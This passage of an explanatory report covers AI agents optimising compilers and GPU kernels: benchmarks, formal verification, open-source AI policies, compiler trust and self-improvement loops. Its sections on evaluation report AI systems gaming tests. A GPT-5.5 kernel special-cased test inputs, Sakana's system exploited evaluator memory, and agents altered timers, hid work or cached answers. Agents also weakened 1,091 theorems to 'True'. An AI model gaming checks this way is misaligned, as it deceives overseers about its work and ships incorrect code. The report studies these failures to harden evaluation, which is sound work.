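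*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), from November, is the most useful independent comparison of current models. It tested six models on 25 tasks taken from real AI software: eleven on single operations, five on larger components, and nine on whole systems for training or serving a model. The models had 12 hours for each single-operation task and 24 hours for each of the others. They could test their work on public examples and submit it for scoring on hidden ones. Another AI model rejected submissions that broke the rules.

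Claude Opus 5.5 did best on 17 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on six. GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Flash, a smaller Chinese model, won one each. GPT-6 Astra led a quarter of the way through the runs, but Claude led by the halfway point. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best result during the second half, and 51 runs set a new best after at least a quarter of the run without progress. Shorter tests, which are common in this field, would have missed many of these gains.

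These rankings show which model is best but not how far each one is ahead of human engineers. Hu and colleagues compared Claude's work with an expert solution on one task, compressing the KV cache of a model that generates video. The expert method groups similar entries, subtracts what they have in common and rounds each remaining number separately. Claude described the remaining numbers by their main patterns of variation, rounded those, and gave the most common values the shortest codes. The expert method made the cache 6.8 times smaller on average and Claude's made it 19.9 times smaller, with better picture quality on both sets of test videos. Techniques of this kind have been common in image and video compression for decades, so Claude's contribution was to apply them well to a new problem. Still, changing the method produced a much larger improvement than most kernel tuning does.

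In real systems, fixing one bottleneck exposes another, a difficulty that benchmarks with separate tasks leave out. *SEIS* (2026) describes agents that worked on a complete inference engine over many sessions. When they made the matrix kernels faster, attention and scheduling took up a larger share of the time. A new decoding method changed the shapes that the kernels had to handle. So the agents had to keep revisiting earlier decisions.

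### Writing GPU code without a compiler

People built machine-learning compilers so that programmers would not have to manage memory, threads and individual instructions on every new chip. The tedium of this work is not an obstacle for an AI agent, so it is unclear whether an agent should still use a compiler or write the low-level code itself.

The Triton compiler normally turns a Triton kernel into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language for its GPUs. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write the PTX from the kernel instead. A test program ran each attempt, compared its output with the original's and measured its speed. The model used the results to identify what was slowing the kernel down, then tried several improvements in parallel. The best one became the starting point for the next round.

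To avoid a weak baseline, Costa and colleagues rewrote the Triton kernels where they could find something faster, then tuned each one for the chip. Across 22 kernels, the AI's code ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's. Simple operations ran at almost the same speed, because memory limits them and leaves little to improve. The largest gain was on a kernel for a model whose adjustments are stored as single bits. The AI's code feeds those bits almost directly to the chip's matrix units, which Triton's compiler doesn't do.

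This is a recent ability. With the same method and budget, the models produced the following results on an ordinary matrix multiplication:

| Model | Speed relative to Triton |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | no acceptable kernel |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.00 |

To check whether the model had memorised good kernels, Costa and colleagues generated random kernels of about 150 lines that did nothing recognisable, and the model translated every one correctly. It also handled kernels with misleading names and comments, following the code rather than the comments.

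The headline speedups somewhat overstate the typical gain because they are the best results found. For attention, the best result was 1.37 times Triton's speed, but five separate runs averaged 1.24. The kernels also work only for fixed input sizes. When Costa and colleagues accepted only kernels that an existing tool could prove correct, most of the advantage disappeared. Attention fell to 0.78 times Triton's speed and matrix multiplication to 0.24, because the tool didn't support many of the newest instructions. The team later extended the tool to cover most of their kernels.

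The AI's search cost up to about $1.50 for most simple operations and $5 to $12 for a matrix multiplication or convolution, while Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds. Whether the search is worth the money depends on how often the kernel runs. If a GPU costs $3 an hour and spends 10% of its time on one kernel, a $12 search that makes the kernel 1.25 times as fast saves 2% of the GPU's time, or 6 cents an hour. The search pays for itself after 200 hours, which is more than a week on one GPU but 12 minutes on a thousand. A company serving a popular model should clearly pay for the search, but a researcher who tries a new model design and discards it the same afternoon should use the compiler.

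### The case for keeping a compiler

Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, makes a more general argument based on how much computation each approach needs. A compiler can plan a program's use of memory in milliseconds with an algorithm that took decades to develop. A language model would need billions of calculations for each of thousands of tokens to reach the same plan. Klaiber compares this with video conversion, where a model runs an existing tool such as FFmpeg instead of trying to generate the converted file token by token.

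This is a convincing argument against using a model for every compilation, but a weak one against Costa and colleagues' method, where the model does the work once and the chips reuse the result. Klaiber expects language models to write many kernels, as well as parts of compilers for new chips. The disagreement is about what agents should write their code in and what tools should check it.

The developers of TVM, an open-source machine-learning compiler, have changed their tools in response. Apache TVM (2026) argued in June that how work should be divided between programmer and compiler depends on how mature the hardware is. Triton hides most of the details, which works well for familiar kernels on familiar chips. TVM's newer language, TIRx, leaves more of them to whoever writes the kernel. According to Apache TVM's *Overview*, a TIRx kernel controls the hardware directly but still shows the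 compiler how the work divides into tiles, and the developers intend the language for agents as well as people.

In November, TVM's developers asked whether agents need a compiler at all. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes them as answering that agents do, though no longer to take care of the details. Optimising a kernel is a long search in which every attempt uses tokens and time. Without shared tools, each agent would have to invent its own way to represent and analyse programs. A common intermediate representation lets developers write those tools once. TVM's developers have built checkers for mistakes in memory access and synchronisation, and they have defined their representation precisely in the proof checker Lean so that verifying a program takes few resources. They suggest that a future compiler might only analyse and verify programs, without compiling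 anything.

Barber, who works at Meta, thinks compilers are splitting into separate tools more than they are disappearing. Traditional compilers use many heuristics to speed up ordinary code. These can make it harder for an agent to search for faster code, because a small edit may trigger a different optimisation and change the speed for reasons unrelated to the edit itself.

He gives an example from OpenAI. Triton used to automatically replace a multiplication followed by an addition with one combined instruction. The combined instruction rounds only once, so the result can change slightly. With numbers rounded to three digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The combined version subtracts 5.60 from the exact product, 5.6088, and gets 0.0088. OpenAI removed the automatic replacement from Triton and used Codex to write the combined instruction explicitly into its own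 kernels wherever they had relied on it. Editing so many kernels would once have been too tedious to consider. Other companies' kernels didn't get the same edit, and Barber recalls some hurried searches through code when people learned of the change.

Engineers at Together AI, a company that rents out AI computing, found instead that agents produced better optimisations with full access to the source code than through an intermediate representation. They had expected a representation to help agents understand a complicated inference engine, because agents spent about 20% of their time reading source code. But even an extended version of PyTorch's representation couldn't express some of the optimisations that agents found. In the engineers' system, Together Compiler, agents rewrite and fuse all the kernels that a model uses to produce a token. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels.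 This year we deleted them* reports 2,118 tokens a second on a B200, compared with 1,649 for the company's best hand-written version. That is 28% faster, but the model was very small, and the gain on a large one may differ.

Most of the help Together AI's engineers gave the agents made the results worse. A library of background knowledge lowered the speedup by 25 to 31%, and strategies written by experts did worse than telling the agent to make the model as fast as possible. The engineers still kept some of a compiler's methods, including a formula that estimates, before any agent starts work, which ways of dividing the model among chips are worth trying. They also built a careful system for measuring speed. So both teams want tools that measure speed and narrow the search, and they disagree mainly about whether the agent should work on the original code or on a compiler's representation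 of it.

Barber declines to name a winner because the tools and the agents are both changing. Costa and colleagues' table supports him, since a team that ran the same test with GPT-5.5 would have concluded that the compiler was clearly better at matrix multiplication.

### Agents and compilers working together

Several systems split the work between an agent and a compiler instead of choosing one. In 2025, for example, AlphaEvolve improved attention code that the XLA compiler had already optimised.

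*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, the April 2026 paper with the bit-counting example, does this at every level of a program. At each step, a directing AI agent can run a stage of LLVM or call another agent to rewrite the source code, the intermediate representation or the assembly code. It can also go back if a step doesn't help. The resulting programs ran on average 1.25 times as fast as with clang's `-O3`, and faster than when agents worked at only one level with the same budget. These were C programs on ordinary processors, so the result may not carry over to GPU kernels.

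One reason for that design was that language models often write incorrect low-level code. Earlier researchers had found error rates of 10 to 90%, and the best unaided model in one test got 42% of its assembly rewrites wrong. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on Costa and colleagues' random kernels suggests this reason is getting weaker, although Astra could test and revise its work. Proving that a fast kernel is correct is still hard, so the case for compilers now depends more on verification.

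Agents can also work with a compiler by adding to it. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, describes PassNet, a project whose developers argue that language models should write compiler passes instead of individual kernels. They concentrate on unusual combinations of operations that PyTorch's compiler handles badly. A good pass improves every model that contains such a combination, including future models, while a hand-tuned kernel helps only where someone installs it. Google's two kernel results differ in the same way. The tiling heuristic applies to any matrix shape Gemini's researchers choose, but the edited attention code works for only one configuration.

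The drawback of a compiler pass is that it must be correct for programs its author has never seen, and agents still struggle to generalise this way, as Guan and colleagues found when they tested agents on LLVM. A single kernel can also exploit details that no general rule would cover. *Conjugate Compilation* (2026) gives an example from speculative decoding, where the draft model and the main model share a chip. The kernel setting that is fastest for one model alone may slow down the other, so the paper's system chooses settings for both based on how they run together. A company with one heavily used model has good reason to pay for tuning this specific, and AI companies now each have several such models.

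## What must be checked before an AI-written speedup can be used?

Before anyone relies on an AI-written speedup, someone has to check that the program still does the same job and runs faster. A company may accept a kernel that works for only one model, as long as it gives that model the right numbers. If the tool belongs to an open-source project, the maintainers must also agree to take the change. And people who run the result need some reason to trust the compiler that built it.

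### Testing a compiler

A compiler bug can break any program the compiler builds, even when the program's source code is correct, so programmers who look for the mistake in their own code won't find it.

Suppose an agent adds a rule to LLVM that replaces x × 2 ÷ 2 with x. This is wrong for 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255 and wrap around to 0 when a result is too large. If x is 200, doubling it gives 400, which wraps around to 144, and halving that gives 72, but the new rule gives 200. The rule is right for every x up to 127, so a test suite that uses only small numbers would pass.

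Test suites in general have this weakness, which is why Kelley objected to relying on one for Bun. A suite covers the cases somebody thought of. Random program generation covers others by writing thousands of small programs, compiling each with two compilers, running both versions and comparing the output. Random values of x would expose the bad rule about half the time. But if a rule fails for only one 64-bit number, random tests will almost certainly miss it.

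The two compilers can also disagree when neither has a bug. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, and each compiler may then produce any result. In *CompCert4Lean*, agents translated the C compiler CompCert from one proof language to another, and the researchers compared the new version with the original in about 22,000 tests. The output differed in 37. Two of those programs had undefined behaviour, and the other 35 mixed code from CompCert and GCC, which pass some data between functions in different ways.

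The researchers also compared the two compilers' intermediate code after each of nine stages, and it was identical for all 18,807 programs they compared with optimisation on. This is stronger evidence than matching output, because an optimisation pass that misses half its opportunities still produces correct programs. To test the comparison, the researchers planted errors in the passes, and every planted error showed up. The method suits a faithful translation but can't check a new optimisation, which is supposed to change the code.

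### Proving that two programs do the same thing

Translation validation can handle new optimisations. It tries to prove that a changed program still does what the original did. Alive2, which Iago uses to check a language model's suggestions, does this for LLVM's intermediate representation. It turns both versions into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for an input on which they differ. For the bad rule above, the solver would return an input such as 200. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the change is correct for every input.

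The method works best on short pieces of code because the solver can run out of time on long ones. Alive2 checks only a limited number of iterations of a loop. Proof tools also have to be updated as hardware changes, as Costa and colleagues found with their GPU kernels.

A verified compiler goes further, because its developers prove once that it translates every program correctly. CompCert's main theorem concerns any source program p and any assembly program a:

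*If compile(p) succeeds and returns a, then everything a can observably do is something that p allows.*

The theorem covers only programs that have no undefined behaviour and that the compiler successfully compiles. A compiler that rejected every program would therefore satisfy it, so even a verified compiler needs ordinary tests to show that it is useful.

### AI-written proofs

Such proofs used to take years. *CompCert4Lean* reports that the first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years. In 2026, agents have made such proofs much faster to write.

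Paraskevopoulou (2026) reports in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* that Claude Opus 4.6 took about 96 hours to prove that one stage of CertiCoq, another verified compiler, is correct. Experts had needed several months to prove a closely related stage correct, though Claude had their proof as a template. Paraskevopoulou guided the model and reviewed its work but wrote none of the proof. The theorem covers only programs that eventually finish. Claude also proved, with a counterexample, that the experts' method for programs that run forever would not carry over.

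The February work covered one stage, but by late September one expert directing many agents had moved the whole verified core of CompCert from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, proved all 4,908 statements on the project's list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction.

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. The first audit of the translated code found that agents had reduced 1,091 theorems to "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True", so the project had built successfully. Another theorem, about floating-point numbers, had lost two of its assumptions during translation and was false as written. The agents discovered this when they failed to prove it and found a counterexample.

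Other agents did most of this auditing by comparing each Lean statement with the original. Reviewing and repairing definitions took about 59% of the 83.5 billion tokens that the project recorded, more than twice as much as the main proof-writing effort. The researchers think they could have stopped reviewing earlier, but even so, the work in such projects is probably shifting from writing proofs to checking what they prove.

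The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the compiled programs faster without breaking the main theorem. It added three new optimisations, each with a proof, without human help. One swaps neighbouring instructions when neither depends on the other's result. But another part of the program may jump straight to the second instruction, and after a swap that jump would also run the first. Astra's version keeps the old order for such jumps and uses the new order for everything else.

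Programs from the improved compiler took 11.7% less time than those from the original CompCert on 29 small benchmarks, and 6.9% less on ten larger tests. GCC's programs took about 20% less time than the original's on the small benchmarks, so Astra closed more than half of that gap. But Astra tuned the compiler on the same programs used for measurement, so the gain on other code may be smaller. The new compiler also takes about twice as long as the original to compile a program, mostly because the Lean version was already that slow.

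This is the best evidence so far that an AI can add optimisations to a compiler with a guarantee of correctness. The guarantee covers only the steps after parsing and before assembly and linking. It also depends on the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, on Lean's proof checker, and on the compilers that turn the Lean code into a working program. Errors in any of these could still produce a wrong program.

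### Rounding and tolerance

Kernels for AI models need a different kind of check, because a correct kernel may not give exactly the same answer as the one it replaces. Computers round floating-point numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of a calculation matters. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and a faster kernel usually splits it differently.

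Evaluators accept answers within a tolerance, which is 0.001 in *KernelBench-Verified*. But if every correct answer in a test is smaller than 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. Some of these tasks had outputs so small that rounding errors could exceed them.

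The choice of test inputs matters as much as the tolerance. KernelBench fills its test matrices with random numbers between 0 and 1. One of its tasks is to replace every negative number with zero, and GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the numbers unchanged whenever the input was the size used in the test. Because the test had no negative numbers, the output was always correct, and the kernel scored as 374 times faster than PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* repeats each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the −1 test catches this shortcut. It keeps the matrix sizes the same because writing a kernel for one size is a legitimate optimisation.

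It's harder to say when lower precision counts as cheating, since AI companies often use quantization to save time. The most important question is whether the model's answers get worse, which *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests by running each kernel inside the complete software that serves a model and measuring the model's accuracy.

### Letting the compiler decide what is allowed

The safest design avoids most of these problems by limiting the AI to choices that cannot make a program incorrect. Chen and colleagues point out that no rule Magellan produces can make the compiler's output incorrect, because LLVM checks that inlining a call is legal before it applies the rule.

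CompCert checks every result of register allocation instead of relying on a proof of the allocation algorithm, which no one has written. The checker itself has been proved correct, and the compiler stops with an error if an allocation is wrong. When agents wrote a new allocator for the Lean version, their mistakes could make programs slower or prevent them from compiling, but couldn't make them incorrect.

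This protection depends on the check being correct. If LLVM's test for legality has a bug, an unusual rule may trigger it more often than the old rule did. The design also restricts the AI to choices already built into the compiler, so it would not have allowed Astra's new optimisations, which needed their own proofs.

### Noise and the best of many attempts

Timings vary from run to run because of heat, other programs and the state of the processor's caches. Averaging reduces the error, but cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs.

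Automated search makes this worse because it picks the best of many measurements. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 variants of a program that are all exactly as fast as the original, and measurements are typically off by 0.5%. The variant with the luckiest measurement will appear about 1.6% faster, which is more than the 0.61% that Magellan gained on clang. The evaluator can correct for this with little extra computing by measuring the winner again and ignoring the score that made it the winner.

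Good practice for measuring small speed differences is to alternate runs of the old and new versions on the same machine. For the first release of the Lean compiler, the researchers ran each small benchmark seven times on one processor core and rotated the order of the compilers. They ran the larger programs only once, some on different days, and warn that small differences in those results may mean nothing.

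### Weak baselines

A precise measurement can still mislead if the original program was unnecessarily slow. Recent NVIDIA chips have special units for multiplying matrices, but PyTorch uses them for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if the programmer changes one setting, which slightly reduces precision. KernelBench left the setting off, so an AI-written kernel could beat PyTorch just by using those units.

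*KernelBench-Verified*, published by researchers at Meta and Stanford in July 2026, turns the setting on and adds the hidden tests. GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, had appeared to write kernels 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch's. With both corrections, its kernels were slower than PyTorch's, running at 0.88 times the speed. On short chains of operations, the setting alone lowered its score from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it further to 0.85.

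The retest shows how much of a reported speedup can come from one setting in the baseline. It doesn't show that AI can't write fast kernels. Each model had five attempts at each problem and could not run its code and learn from the results, which is how agents normally make progress. At a kernel-writing contest at the MLSys conference in May 2026, a fully autonomous agent won one category, ahead of a human-assisted entry from the same team, according to SyFI (2026).

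A speedup may also have a drawback that the benchmark doesn't account for. GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more GPU memory at their peak than PyTorch did in 28% of cases. Such a kernel might not run at all on a chip whose memory is already full.

### What happened at Sakana AI

The best-known false speedup came from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025, it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company reported speedups of up to 381 times on one operation and 147 times on another.

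Other people tested the kernels and couldn't reproduce the gains. Within days the company admitted that its system had used a memory exploit in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, in a statement quoted in the news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a flaw of this kind in KernelBench. The test ran the original program before the new kernel, so the new kernel could receive the same block of memory for its output, with the correct answers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result would then pass, because the original program had already filled in the rest. Running the new kernel first removes the problem.

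Sakana's researchers published a revised paper in September 2025, with a new test system and more modest claims. Their improved method averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on KernelBench, or 1.49 times after they excluded the flawed tasks. Some of the cheating kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast as the original. An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores best, so it will find any flaw in the test, even if nobody intends it to.

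The revised test system varies the inputs and the model's initial values, and it times each kernel in several ways. Lange and colleagues also used language models to check kernels for errors before testing them on real hardware. These checks were correct 73 to 82% of the time, which is accurate enough to discard unpromising kernels but not to approve one.

### How evaluators responded

Later benchmarks treat cheating as something to expect. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), NVIDIA's benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. Four tricks accounted for most of them:

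| Trick | How it works | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | The kernel calculates with fewer digits than the task requires and converts the result back | 6.4% |
| Altered timer | The code replaces the function that measures elapsed time | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | The kernel does part of the calculation in a separate queue that the timer doesn't follow | 2.5% |
| Saved answers | The code stores results during the correctness check and returns them during the speed test | 1.6% |

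NVIDIA caught these tricks with automatic checks and AI review, but may have missed others. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, gives credit only if the evaluator can validate the output and trace the measured time to the submitted kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* makes most of the tricks pointless by running the timer in a separate process that the kernel can't reach and measuring how quickly the whole system produces tokens. Work hidden in another queue then either delays the tokens or makes them wrong.

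Researchers still have to check old results before comparing new systems with them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest kernel in the archive, checked whether it cheated or merely called PyTorch, and moved on to the next fastest if it did.

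The problem isn't limited to GPUs. Luu's regex engine looked faster than Rust's until he tried it on searches the agent hadn't seen. A company's own production figures are more reliable, since a kernel that skips its work will soon damage the service. So Google's 1% saving on Gemini's training deserves more weight than any benchmark result in the hundreds.

### What open-source projects accept

A correct and well-measured speedup to a compiler reaches most users only if the compiler's maintainers accept it. Four major projects now have written rules, and they differ widely:

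| Project | AI-written code | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Zig | Banned | The ban also covers AI translation, editing and bug-finding |
| GCC | Declined if "legally significant" | Maintainers may accept short changes and test cases |
| Rust | Allowed as an experiment | A reviewer must agree in advance, and the code must not be critical |
| LLVM | Allowed | A person must read it all first and answer for it |

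GCC's *AI Policy* dates from July 2026. According to lechynte (2026), in *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*, "legally significant" means more than roughly 15 lines, the length at which copyright begins to matter. LLVM leaves the copyright risk with contributors, who must make sure they have the right to submit the code. GCC will review its rule by the start of 2027.

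The Rust project's *LLM Usage Policy*, which covers the compiler's main repository, requires contributors to disclose AI-written code and test it thoroughly. It rules out changes that might undermine Rust's safety guarantees, although established members may use their own judgement. If more than half of the changes merged in six weeks are AI-written, the project stops merging new ones until the share falls.

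LLVM could accept Magellan's 143-line inlining rule once a person had read it and was ready to defend it. GCC's maintainers would have to decline an equivalent rule, however good it was, and Zig's would also refuse one. Rust's maintainers might accept one, since a rule that chooses only among legal options is unlikely to cause a safety problem, but the author would first have to find a willing reviewer.

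### Why maintainers are wary

*Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the ban. Helping a newcomer finish a first contribution often takes Zig's team longer than making the change themselves. They help anyway because some newcomers become trusted experts, including one who wrote much of Zig's cryptography library. In Cro's words, "you bet on the contributor, not on the contents of their first PR" (pull request, or proposed change). The team can learn little about a contributor from an AI-written contribution.

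Most of the AI-written changes Zig received were also bad. Some didn't compile, and some first contributions were 10,000 lines long. Cro accepts that a person could use AI well, but thinks Zig has enough other contributors that it doesn't need to take the risk.

Rust's maintainers have similar complaints. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, writes that a polished change used to be a sign that its author had worked hard and understood the code, but may no longer be a sign of either. Some newcomers proposed risky optimisations as their first contribution, and others pasted reviewers' questions into a chatbot and replied with its answers.

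The case for allowing AI is partly that it can do useful work, and the Rust policy acknowledges that many of the project's members think so. Strict rules can also exclude people. In the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, one participant asks whether the rule bans dictation software that uses a language model to correct misheard words, and says that such a ban would be a problem for accessibility. Zig's *Code of Conduct* is the strictest, banning AI even for finding bugs. Cro's argument about investing in people seems weaker for bug-finding, because a real bug is worth fixing however it was found. The other three projects allow AI-assisted bug-finding if a person checks the result.

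### Review as the constraint

All these rules respond to a shortage of reviewers. Agents can write changes much faster than before, but the number of people who can judge them has hardly changed. Nelson counted 1,281 open pull requests in Rust's main repository in August 2026. Zig gets far more pull requests than its core team can handle, and Cro says good ones have waited so long that the contributors may have lost interest. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* reports a rise in AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025.

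None of the projects says how much of its backlog AI has caused. Nelson admits that Rust has long had more people who want to write code than people willing to review it. There is therefore strong evidence that review limits these projects, but the evidence that AI has made the shortage of reviewers much worse comes mainly from maintainers' own accounts.

Better testing would help only partly. Nelson says that much of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea and how the code should develop. Rust's policy forbids treating an AI review as a substitute for a human one. LLVM's "golden rule" is that a change should be worth more to the project than the time its reviewers put into it.

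Speedups are easier to check than most contributions, since a proof can show whether an optimisation is correct and a careful benchmark can show whether it helps. LLVM's policy lists a change that came with an Alive2 proof as an example of a good contribution. Reviewers then only have to decide whether the gain justifies the extra code. Larger changes are also harder to review. A person can read Magellan's rule in an afternoon, but Astra's work on the verified compiler added or removed 2,833 lines.

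A company that keeps its own copy of a compiler, as Bun's team did with Zig's, doesn't need anyone's permission to change it. Other users then don't get the changes, but an AI company that mainly wants to speed up its own work may not mind.

### Trusting the compiler itself

Even if people have read every line of a compiler's source code, the compiler they run may do something that isn't in that code. Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, explained why in a 1984 lecture.

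One harmless example is `\n`, which C programmers write for the character that starts a new line. The computer stores that character as the number 10. A C compiler written in C can handle it with a line of code that means, in effect, "when you see `\n`, produce `\n`". The number 10 appears nowhere in the source. It ends up in the compiler only because the previous compiler, which built this one, already contained it.

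Harmful behaviour can survive in the same way. Someone can alter a compiler's executable so that it adds the same alteration to every new version of itself. The source code can still be clean, so reading it won't reveal the change.

One safeguard is a reproducible build, in which the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Several people can then build a program independently and compare the results. A difference means that something unexpected happened on someone's machine. Developers have to remove everything that varies between builds, such as the date or the order in which the disk lists files. Speedups can make this harder. When several threads share the work, the output may depend on which finishes first, a risk related to one that Zig's developers saw in Bun's parallel compiler.

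Reproducible builds don't help if everyone uses the same altered compiler, because all the results will match. The answer is to bring in a second, independent compiler, a method that David A. Wheeler described in 2005. Suppose A is the compiler under suspicion and B is one that other people wrote:

1. Compile A's source code twice, once with A and once with B. The two resulting programs contain different instructions, because A and B make different choices, but they should behave identically.
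2. Use each of the two programs to compile A's source code again. Since they should behave identically, the two new files should be the same, byte for byte.

If the files differ, either the build isn't reproducible or one of the compilers has added something. If they match, A can have added hidden code only if B added the same code.

Few people have a second compiler that can build a large modern one, but agents might make such compilers much cheaper. Carlini's C compiler, for example, cost under $20,000. It can't build GCC or clang, because both use C++ and it doesn't compile C++. It also isn't fully independent, because it is written in Rust and the Rust compiler relies on LLVM.

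Both safeguards show only that a compiler matches its source code. If a person or an AI puts harmful code in the source, every build will contain it and every comparison will still succeed. Someone still has to read the code, which is difficult when agents produce hundreds of thousands of lines in under two weeks, as they did for Bun.

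## What would the self-improvement loop look like, step by step?

Once a speedup has passed checks like these, the people and agents looking for the next one can use it. Older technologies have helped improve themselves in the same way. For example, engineers design new computer chips with software that runs on existing chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out.

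A faster compiler or kernel can help produce the next one in three ways, which differ greatly in strength:

- Self-compilation: a compiler compiles its own source code, so a new optimisation also speeds up the compiler.
- The tool loop: faster builds and tests let agents try more ideas in a day, including ideas for faster tools.
- The compute loop: faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, which pays for more or better agents, and those agents look for faster kernels.

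### A compiler that compiles itself

The Rust compiler is a Rust program, so its developers need a Rust compiler to build it. They wrote the first one in another language, OCaml, but stopped using that early compiler long ago. They now build each new version with a slightly older one, according to Rust's *What Bootstrapping does*. GCC normally builds itself three times in a row, as GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes.

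Suppose a new version of a compiler contains an optimisation that makes programs run in 10% less time. The old version takes 100 minutes to compile the new version's source code, and applying the optimisation takes no extra time.

1. The old compiler compiles the new source code in 100 minutes. The result, stage 1, can apply the new optimisation to other programs. But the old compiler produced stage 1 without that optimisation, so stage 1 itself runs no faster than before.
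2. Stage 1 compiles the same source code, again in 100 minutes. It applies the new optimisation as it goes, so the result, stage 2, is a faster program.
3. Stage 2 compiles the source code once more, in 90 minutes. The result, stage 3, is identical to stage 2.

After that, further rebuilds change nothing. A compiler's output depends on its source code and the program it receives, not on how fast the compiler runs. Stages 1 and 2 come from the same source code, so they produce the same output from the same input. When each compiles the compiler's source, stage 1 produces stage 2 and stage 2 produces stage 3. Stages 2 and 3 therefore match byte for byte, according to jyn.dev's *Why is Rust's build system uniquely hard to use?*. Mathematicians call such a result a fixed point, because feeding it back into the process returns the same thing.

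GCC uses the fixed point as a test, since a difference between stages 2 and 3 means the compiler isn't working properly. Wheeler's method for finding hidden code in a compiler relies on the same fact. Rust's developers give users stage 2 but mostly work with stage 1, because a second build takes so long.

A compiler that compiles itself therefore gains speed from each new optimisation only once. If Google rebuilt clang with Magellan's inlining rule, clang would run 0.61% faster, and rebuilding it ten more times would add nothing. Any further speedup would have to come from another new optimisation.

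The gain can also be negative. If the new optimisation in the example took 15 minutes to apply, stage 2 would need 0.9 × 115 = 103.5 minutes to compile the source code, so the compiler would become slower even though the optimisation made every other program faster.

### Faster tools and more trials

Faster tools let people and agents test more of their ideas. Suppose an agent trying to speed up a program takes 30 minutes for each trial: 5 for the model to come up with a change and write it, 10 for the toolchain to build the program, and 15 to measure the program's speed. If a better compiler halves the build time, each trial takes 25 minutes, and the agent can run 1.2 times as many trials in the same time.

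Amdahl's law gives the general rule. If a tool takes up a share p of the cycle and becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes S times as fast:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 1/3 and s is 2, so S is 1 / (2/3 + 1/6) = 1.2.

The law also limits the gain, because the rest of the cycle takes as long as before. If builds take a tenth of the cycle, even a compiler that finished instantly would make the cycle only 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as fast. For TPDE, the quick back end for LLVM, the law predicts a 16% speedup in compilation from start to finish, close to the 17% its developers measured.

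The table applies the law to the invented 30-minute cycle for an agent that works around the clock:

| Build speed | Build time | Whole cycle | Trials per day | Build's share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 min | 30 min | 48 | 0.33 |
| 2× | 5 min | 25 min | 58 | 0.20 |
| 4× | 2.5 min | 22.5 min | 64 | 0.11 |
| 8× | 1.25 min | 21.25 min | 68 | 0.06 |
| Instant | 0 min | 20 min | 72 | 0 |

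The first doubling of build speed adds about ten trials a day, and the third adds only four.

The gains AI has found inside mature compilers are too small to matter much in this cycle. Even if clang took up the whole ten-minute build, making it 0.61% faster would save less than four seconds, or about 0.2% of the cycle. That is enough for one extra trial every ten days. A speedup like Bun's fourfold faster Zig build, or the larger improvements to the Linux kernel's build, would make a substantial difference.

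These figures assume that the agent waits for each step to finish. Many searches instead build one candidate while measuring another. If measuring takes 15 minutes and only one machine can do it, the search completes one trial every 15 minutes, and a faster compiler would free some computing power without adding trials.

### When a loop accelerates

A faster tool may speed up work on the next improvement. But that improvement tends to be harder to find, because people can discover each idea only once and usually find the easy ones first.

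A simple growth model weighs these effects against each other. Let A be the tool's speed, starting at 1. The model's formula for A's growth rate, meaning the percentage by which A rises in a year, is:

growth rate = k · A^(φ − β)

The constant k is the growth rate at the start. The feedback strength φ (phi) is the percentage by which work on the next improvement speeds up when the tool gets one per cent faster. The difficulty β (beta) is the percentage by which that same one per cent gain raises the work needed for each further step. If β is 0.5, doubling the tool's speed makes the next one per cent gain take about 1.41 times as much work.

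If φ is greater than β, the tool improves by a larger percentage each year. If they are equal, the percentage stays the same. If φ is smaller, the tool keeps getting faster, but by a smaller percentage each year.

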